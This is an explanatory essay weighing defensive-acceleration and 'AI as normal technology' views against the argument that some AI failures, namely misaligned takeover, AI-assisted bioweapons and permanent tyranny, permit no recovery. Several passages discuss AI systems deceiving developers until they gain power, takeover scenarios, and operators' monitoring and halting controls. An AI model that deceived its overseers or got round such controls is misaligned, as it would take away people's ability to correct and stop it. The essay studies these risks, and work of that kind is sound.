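# How advocates of defensive acceleration and of AI as normal technology answer the objection that some AI failures allow no recovery

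## The strategies of adaptation and who holds them

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), adaptation means changing society so that people can live with whatever the technology turns out to do. A government might pay for cleaner indoor air, for example, or for hospital networks that can withstand an intrusion. It can instead restrict the technology itself by licensing the companies that train powerful models, limiting exports of the chips they train on, or banning the publication of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI are called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.

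Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who favour adaptation, illustrate the difference with fraudulent email in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. An attacker can have an AI model write a persuasive message to an employee of a large company. The model cannot distinguish fraud from marketing, because the scraped personal details, the stolen passwords and the plan that joins them are in the attacker's own software. Training the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss the attack. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Such protections, placed where the harm would occur rather than inside the AI model, are called downstream defences.

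### Preventing, hardening, containing and recovering

Advocates of adaptation usually speak of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand shocks, limit the harm they do and recover from them. Resilience includes several kinds of work, and the way a city deals with fire helps distinguish them.

Prevention stops a fire from starting, as when a city bans fireworks in a dry summer and inspects old wiring. Hardening means preparing buildings in advance, for example by using brick, so that a fire does little or no damage. Containment happens during the fire, when sprinklers and fire crews keep it to one house. Recovery comes afterwards, when insurers pay out and builders rebuild the street.

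Each strategy has a counterpart in AI. A company that withholds a dangerous model is preventing harm. Filtering air so that an engineered virus would spread poorly is hardening. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs such as circuit breakers gave markets a way to contain the next one. A hospital that restores its patient records from a backup after a cyberattack is recovering. Some measures fit more than one strategy (a fast vaccine contains an outbreak in the first city and hardens the next), but recovery, unlike hardening, always requires survivors with the means to rebuild. A city that loses one district to fire can draw on the others. If every district burned on the same night with everyone in it, only measures taken beforehand could have helped.

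### Three groups

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, has become an influential writer on technology well beyond cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2023). His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) replied to a manifesto for technology and markets that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is harmful, but thought the manifesto neglected the question of which technologies to develop. Some make attack easier and others make defence easier, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit to favour defence on its own. He called his alternative d/acc, in which "acc" is acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Others have since taken up the idea. The podcast 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator whose cofounder Matt Clifford co-led the first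 AI Safety Summit, had opened a programme called def/acc for people who want to build defensive companies. The incubator covers participants' living costs for 12 weeks and receives an option to invest $250,000. Later that year the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) of a one-day summit at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The summit's themes ranged from biodefence to longevity.

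Narayanan and Kapoor come from a more sceptical tradition. Their earlier project, a newsletter and book called *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with dubious and harmful uses of AI already on the market. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that may well transform society, but over decades. Their argument depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability or product through society as distinct from its invention. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, and the long process of getting from laboratory to deployment gives institutions many places to intervene. Powerful technologies have always had effects nobody foresaw, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat as a reason to prepare for surprises. They made this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in answer to some readers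 who took "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. They are still fairly confident. Asked how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks, Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, "We have work to do but we're on track."

A looser group of policy researchers, including Jamie Bernardi and his co-authors and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the time it takes a capability to spread. A new capability tends to appear first in a few expensive frontier models, and others reach it later as costs fall. This interval is an adaptation buffer, during which a society can build defences against a capability it has already seen demonstrated. This approach requires fewer commitments than the other two. Its holders need not decide whether AI is a tool or a new kind of mind, and they can also support rules for AI developers. But they do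 need the interval to be long enough to build defences, and a government that uses it to do so.

### Why adaptation appeals

All three groups doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI scarce for long. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent. The core techniques are public, rival states can match the most advanced models within months, and models that anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted to restrict capabilities permanently would have to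 keep expanding its controls, from chips to published models and perhaps to the movements of researchers.

Buterin reached a similar view in 2023. He wrote that unless a world government can find every small group with a few processors, someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI. But he seems less sure than Narayanan and Kapoor that hardware offers no bottleneck. He has proposed cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent in an emergency, which would require governments to find and throttle most of the chips.

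Adaptation is also attractive because it depends less on accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which in their judgment has not happened, while the spread of AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed surprised most observers. They also cite a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2021. His technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. If even a forecaster who predicts the technology well can misjudge its social effects, a law written for one expected danger may miss the one that arises, whereas better software security helps against several. However, the example also suggests that forecasts of rapid technical progress deserve some trust, which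 is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor.

Buterin also fears whoever would do the restricting. He worries that AI could let a very small elite watch and control an entire country, leaving opponents no distant province in which to regroup. In 2023 he asked his followers online whether they would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone wait ten years. He varied the platform and the monopolist, which could be a company, a government or a multinational body. In all nine polls most respondents chose delay, and in seven they did so by at least two to one. Buterin admits that the polls were small. The results show distrust of a monopolist among the people who answered, but they support adaptation less than they may seem to, because a ten-year delay for everyone is itself a severe restriction.

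Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about tyranny than about brittleness and overreach. If many applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Their example of overreach is the United States government's attempts to control encryption. The government limited exports, proposed a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. The precedent is a fair warning about governments that restrict a technology whose dangers they overrate, but the groups still disagree about whether people overrate the dangers of AI, and the precedent cannot settle that.

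### Where the groups differ

In his 2023 essay, Buterin placed AI in the small class of events in which one form of life overtakes another, such as humans surpassing monkeys. He rejected the view that it is "just another technology", in the much larger class that includes the printing press and the aeroplane. About seventeen months later, Narayanan and Kapoor argued almost the opposite, and complained that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as a separate species.

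The disagreement extends to probabilities. In his 2023 essay, Buterin gives no estimate of his own but cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will literally kill everyone. In 2024, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reminded him that he had said around 10 percent the year before. Buterin answered that he had come down to 8 or 9, mainly because AI seemed to him to have advanced more slowly than many people expected. In a filmed debate in August 2025 he gave 12 percent. Wiblin called a number near 10 percent almost maximally inconvenient, because at one in a thousand the benefits of speed would plainly win, and at one in two the present course would be madness. Buterin agreed that he felt the pressure. D/acc makes most sense as a policy for someone whose estimate falls in that range, since it calls for continuing to build while being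 selective about what to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe mean much, so they do not argue for a lower one. An insurer can price car accidents from a long record of similar events, and a poker player can work out the odds because the rules fix the possibilities. AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a precise model, so an estimate is one person's judgment, and such judgments differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case in July 2024, in an essay on why existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

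Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to give a probability does not mean they put it at zero, and they do not claim certainty. They say they describe the median outcome. This is reasonable, but someone worried about extinction can accept the whole description and still ask about the cases far from the median.

They also treat the speed of AI progress differently. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of "fast takeoff", in which AI capability rises sharply within a short time. Buterin accepts the premise for the sake of argument. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

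Narayanan and Kapoor think governments often cannot pursue adaptation and restriction together without tradeoffs, which makes these differences matter more. Releasing models openly spreads defensive tools and keeps any one company from dominating, which helps if AI is normal technology, but it would also make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one is possible. Nonproliferation has the reverse effects. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers pursue openness cautiously and stay ready to change direction.

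### The objection

Confidence in adaptation rests on Buterin's reading of history, in which one version of a civilization's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. London cleared its smog, and countries helped the ozone layer recover under the Montreal Protocol. He insists that people had to work for both. Both repairs took decades, however, and the people who made them had lived through the damage. Buterin observes in the same essay that a climate disaster, a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands of civilization to rebuild from, while a superintelligent AI that turned on humanity might leave no survivors.

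An irrecoverable failure is one after which humanity cannot regain its former prospects. Examples are extinction and a permanent loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the authority of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. The irrecoverability objection is that strategies built on adapting after harm do not work against such failures, because no one is left who can adapt.

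Advocates of adaptation have three replies:

- Fast, irreversible failure is implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace of deployment and the continued control of people over AI systems to rule it out in practice.
- Warnings will come first. An AI system that behaves dangerously should fail in some minor role before anyone trusts it with a major one, and a smaller, survivable failure of this kind, a warning incident, would reveal the danger in time.
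- Resilience can go together with targeted prevention. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Buterin as writing that people who want to avoid an "irreversible trap" cannot rely on accelerating good technologies alone, and reports that he would add liability rules and regulatory safeguards.

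## The case that some AI failures allow no second attempt

The objection predates all three strategies. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, set it out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they reach and how badly they harm each one. A life sentence is terminal for one person, genocide is terminal for a people, and a deep worldwide recession reaches everyone but is endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because it would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom counts even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

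People learned to manage most familiar dangers by suffering them repeatedly. Bostrom's examples include influenza, car accidents and Chernobyl. He describes this reactive approach as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", and calls it unworkable for existential risks because nobody could learn from the error. Governments would have to act on foresight and bear the costs before anyone had seen the harm. He adds that they cannot wait for a demonstration, because it "might itself be the end". Buterin's favourite cases, the London smog and the ozone layer, are both examples of the reactive approach.

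Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, draws a strict standard from the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity needs institutions good enough to prevent every such catastrophe across its entire future. The catastrophes he means are extinction, a collapse of civilization from which nobody could rebuild, and a world permanently stuck in a terrible condition.

Bostrom gives two reasons to discount societies' record of coping with every technology so far, which advocates of adaptation can cite. In 2002 he argued that nobody can look back on their own extinction. Even if most planets like Earth lost their inhabitants early, every observer would live on a planet that had escaped and would see a history of survival. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he accepts that natural hazards such as supervolcanoes are very unlikely to cause extinction within a century, but points out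 that people have no track record of surviving the dangers they are now creating.

Some of the reassuring history was also luck. In October 1962, a Soviet submarine near Cuba was out of radio contact and under depth charges when its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Ord recounts that the political officer's consent would have been enough to fire it on any of the other three submarines in the group, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

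### Inventions that nobody can take back

Adaptation also assumes that a society can deal with a technology after seeing what it does. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), questions this by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

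Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's version, a bomb requires only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of scarce uranium or plutonium, so any capable science student could destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people in today's population.

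The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction.

The paper supports the irrecoverability objection less directly than its imagery suggests. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade. Survivors could rebuild after many such events, so the hypothesis could be true even if the world never suffers an irrecoverable failure. He mentions a stronger version, in which the default is extinction or permanent ruin, but sets it aside.

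His argument about timing is a bigger problem for adaptation. There may be little time between when everyone can see a danger and when the defence must be working. The defence may even be needed before everyone sees the danger, if the danger leaves room for denial or if experts cannot explain it without teaching people how to cause it. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might post a method of mass killing based on it the next. International agreement can take decades. The superpowers faced an undisputed danger of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament.

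### Takeover by misaligned AI

Critics of adaptation have three failures in mind, and each destroys something different. One is a takeover, a permanent loss of control to an AI system that pursues its own goals. Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present research leads to a failure that allows no second attempt. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes alignment as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

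The argument that some AI failures allow no second attempt starts from ordinary engineering. Developers make an AI system safer by testing it, finding where it misbehaves and correcting it. They can do this while the system is too weak to take over, because they can still retrain it after it fails. But a sufficiently capable system could take over if its goals led it to. Developers must then rely on methods they have tested only on weaker systems, and if those methods fail, nobody will be able to use what they learn to correct the system. An employer has a mild version of this problem with a clerk who has only handled petty cash. Years of honest accounts are some evidence of what the clerk would do with the combination to the vault, but the employer can find out for certain only by handing it over.

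Yudkowsky made the point earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which holds that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He also warns against expecting AI to stay at human level for long, citing AlphaZero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for about a day and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. *The Problem* gives a physical reason to expect AI to move past human level quickly. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

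The argument is weakest where it moves from tested systems to untested ones, since evidence from weaker systems may well carry over. In a discussion of the online essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader suggested that the idea of a first critical try does not really apply if progress is slow enough and tests on weaker models generalise reasonably well. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how developers might proceed, with people aligning an AI about as able as themselves, that AI aligning a slightly stronger successor, and so on. In the essay's scenario, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed, doing 100,000 years of research each year.

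These replies would narrow the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous use, perhaps by a great deal, but a failure in that first use would be just as final. The imagined researchers are also assumed to be trustworthy, when the question is whether anyone could know that they are. Still, people can check a system of roughly their own ability much better than one far beyond them, so gradual progress would be safer than the single leap that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has challenged Narayanan and Kapoor on how gradual progress will be, among other points.

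An AI takeover could allow no recovery even if it didn't cause extinction, the outcome people usually picture. In Bostrom's 2002 example of extinction, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But he also describes a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the wrong goals, in a world where some form of advanced life continues. Any people left in such a world might understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they could not regain the authority to do anything about it.

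### Mass death from AI-assisted weapons

Here people use AI for some of the skill they need to cause harm deliberately. Bostrom worried in 2002 about a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of those it infects. He cited Australian researchers who had modified mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive for pest control. The altered virus killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers published their work openly.

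In a later paper, Bostrom explains why biology is a special case. He imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. The world could probably survive this, and most cities would escape. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. This scenario does not require AI, but an AI model that gave reliable expert help could reduce the team size, training or time needed, so more groups could try.

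Humanity might recover from such an attack, even though the deaths could not be undone. A pathogen that killed half of all people would leave about four billion. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the loss of a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than the loss of everyone. The attack would be an irrecoverable failure only if too few people survived to continue the species, or if the survivors could not rebuild. Bostrom raised the second possibility in 2002, arguing that a primitive society might lack the resources to recover because industrial society has already used much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore. He also noted that surviving records of past technology would help, and he judged a permanent failure to rebuild much less probable than sudden extinction.

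Of the three failures, an engineered plague is the one where adapting afterwards could help most. But knowledge of how to make the weapon may survive the attack. In the story of the easy atomic bomb, that knowledge becomes dangerous again as soon as survivors can make glass and electricity. Survivors of an engineered plague would face the same danger unless they had found a defence, so recovery might only return them to the point where the first attack became possible.

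### Permanent seizure of power by a few people

A small group might also use obedient AI to make its rule permanent. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes people who control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and impose their values on the world. Alignment, in the narrow sense of an AI that does what its makers want, would not prevent this and could make it easier. Buterin fears a similar outcome, in which an elite leaves its opponents nowhere to regroup.

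Under a regime that used AI to entrench itself, the public would lose the ability to replace its rulers or try another way of living, and with it the means of correcting later mistakes. This could happen without many deaths or any loss of knowledge, and factories, hospitals and libraries might all survive. The loss is irrecoverable only if the regime is permanent, which is hard to achieve because rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. The case for permanence therefore rests largely on AI taking over surveillance and enforcement, and on no outside power being strong enough to intervene.

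Measures to prevent one irrecoverable failure, such as an engineered plague, can raise the risk of another, such as permanent tyranny. To guard against easily made weapons, Bostrom considers a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He estimated in 2019 that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. He concedes that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress". He leaves open how to weigh these dangers against each other.

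### A constructed example

Fast recovery does not answer the objection, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world will experience 50 serious AI failures, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being terminal. The chance of surviving all 50 is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60 percent, however quickly the world recovers from the failures that are not terminal.

Now suppose that resilience improves so much that the world recovers from every non-terminal failure in a day instead of a decade. Many people are spared great suffering, but the chance of survival is still about 60 percent because it does not depend on the speed of recovery. It rises only if there are fewer serious failures or each is less likely to be terminal. With 10 failures instead of 50, the chance of survival rises to about 90 percent. With 50 failures that each have a 0.1 percent chance of being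 terminal, it rises to about 95 percent.

Ord's demand that humanity never once fail is stricter still. If each failure has a 1 percent chance of being terminal, the probability of survival falls to about 37 percent after 100 failures and less than 1 percent after 500, and it continues towards zero. Lasting safety requires the risk to shrink quickly enough that the sum of all future risks is finite. Learning can help. If each survived failure cut the next one's terminal risk by a tenth, starting from 1 percent, the chance of surviving 50 failures would be about 90 percent.

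The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. But nobody knows whether AI failures of a given kind can be terminal at all, and that uncertainty applies to every failure at once. If there is an 80 percent chance that none of the 50 failures could be terminal and a 20 percent chance that each carries a 5 percent risk, the average risk per failure is still 1 percent, but the overall chance of survival is about 82 percent, not 60. In the bad case, however, the chance of surviving all 50 is only 8 percent.

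### What the objection leaves open

The argument so far describes what would follow from a terminal failure but does not show that one is likely. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and labelled this his subjective opinion. Ord puts the risk over the next 100 years at one in six, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Both figures cover all existential risks, not AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The lack of a second chance cannot be used to choose between these estimates, because the same argument would apply to a disaster with a one-in-a-million probability.

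The ranking in Bostrom's 2002 paper is a reason for modesty, because someone can be right that certain failures would be final and still predict poorly which of them to expect. Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, though he warned that he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first, and that technology has not arrived. He put the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, just ahead of badly programmed superintelligence.

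Some critics reject the category of unrecoverable failures. Another IEET essay argues that people are neither powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone nor too weak to recover from their errors. If that argument rests on past recoveries, it is open to Bostrom's objection that only survivors have a record to consult. *Endgame Philosophy* complains instead that Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that it excludes disasters causing mass suffering across the planet. This does not refute the argument that some failures allow no second attempt, but it is a fair warning about priorities, because a government concerned only with such failures could neglect far more common harms.

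The objection also does not show that prevention is feasible. In 2002 Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop the development of a commercially valuable technology that requires neither rare materials nor large factories, and he thought a watertight ban would be extremely difficult. For some technologies a single breach could be fatal, so prevention, like adaptation, would have to work every time. If 50 groups try to build a forbidden system and controls have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all of them is again about 60 percent. Bostrom was prepared to consider preemptive force against a state that refused to join the necessary controls, which suggests how drastic reliable prevention could be.

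Finally, hardening is useful even if the objection is right. It protects people during the first attack, and enough of it could turn a terminal pathogen into an endurable one. In the constructed example, hardening lowers the 1 percent. Bostrom recommended this kind of work two decades before Buterin did, under the name differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His list included vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and he noted that measures against ordinary epidemics also reduce the risk from engineered ones. He also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against the other dangers. By 2019 he had written that the approach cannot by itself deal with dangers in which destruction keeps its advantage even after the protective technologies have matured.

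## The reply that fast, irreversible failure is implausible

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection mainly by doubting that AI could do irreversible damage quickly, because they see many slow steps between a capable model and a large effect on the world. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion comes last, and it may require new laws, new habits or a different kind of firm. Even if a laboratory could invent a startling new method overnight, its customers might still need years to make much use of it.

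### Speed limits

People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old, and they found none that used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of this lag to safety, since testers struggle to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool could use a diagnosis that a doctor had made.

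Offices and factories change slowly too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

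An AI system can learn some things only in the real world. AlphaZero could improve within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which supply better data. But this loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives an example of the kind of fault that field trials reveal, in which driverless Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked incessantly at one another. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers scale those up quickly.

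Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI methods will improve explosively, partly because researchers in the field have tended to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In September 2025 they applied it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. For example, a program that designed drugs a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the results of trials in patients.

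### Power and human control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They reject the single scale of intelligence on which writers on superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines. People gained power through knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology. Modern humans, who can alter the climate, are in that sense already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors.

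Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that a capable system must become a powerful one. They would rather stop such a system from gaining power. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power whatever people do, so they work on alignment in the hope that it will use that power well.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without approving its every action. Constant approval would either waste most of the benefit of automation or lead reviewers to approve actions without checking them. An operator can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible, and install a mechanism that halts it when it crosses a safety threshold. The operator can also give it access only to what its task requires, a principle that cybersecurity engineers call least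 privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of such control, and they expect businesses to want it because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. In September 2025, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

This reply depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could talk its operators into anything could get past most of the safeguards.

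Kapoor defended the position in a May 2025 debate with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring and verifying AI systems. Lifland expected that role to last only until AI systems became better at monitoring one another. He conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, but thought it much less likely than continued rapid progress.

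### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines a speculative risk as one that may really be zero, where research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. The asteroid was either on a collision course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10 percent, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

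Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources to do so. They reply that a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might break traffic laws or steal, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more responsibility. A deceptive system might avoid this by behaving well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help detect deception.

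A risk can be speculative in this sense without being small. YR4 was a speculative risk when the estimate stood at 2 percent. In the last calculation in the previous section, which had the same form, an 80 percent chance that no AI failure could be terminal still left an 18 percent chance that one would be. The asteroid is an unusually convenient case because astronomers could study it without making an impact more likely. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want more of that research. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap between weak systems and strong ones, settling the question may require building the dangerous system.

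### The case against probability estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor make their fullest case against assigning probabilities to extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter in July 2024. In *At a glance*, they still list it among their foundational essays. They grant at the outset that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but argue that governments cannot make up for the missing evidence with a forecaster's estimate.

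They think a grounded estimate is possible for only one existential risk, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Estimates of extinction from AI have no comparable record of smaller events or physics to draw on.

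Forecasters are left to rely on judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave forecasters months to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

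Track records would not show which forecasters to trust, either. AI as Normal Technology describes a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below a floor, ε, of 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, their average scores differ by an amount on the order of ε². Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, and averaging over N forecasts shrinks its effect only in proportion to 1/√N. It therefore takes around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts for the better forecaster to reliably come out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the gap is on the order of ε³, and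 it takes around a trillion forecasts.

A forecaster could overstate rare dangers by orders of magnitude without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor think incentives encourage forecasters to do so. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher estimate. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. They argue that a liberal government must justify restricting its citizens' freedom, and that an estimate with no method behind it doesn't provide that justification. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

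This is a strong argument against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is low. If no forecasting record can show whether 1 percent or one in a million is the right estimate, none can support the lower figure either. A reader commenting on the essay made much the same point and added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger less persuasive, and leave them aside because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is defensible for justifying coercion, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

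### The AI Futures Project's critique

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes six claims in the original essay. Its authors include Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, saying that Alexander's response mostly talked past them, but they addressed some of its points.

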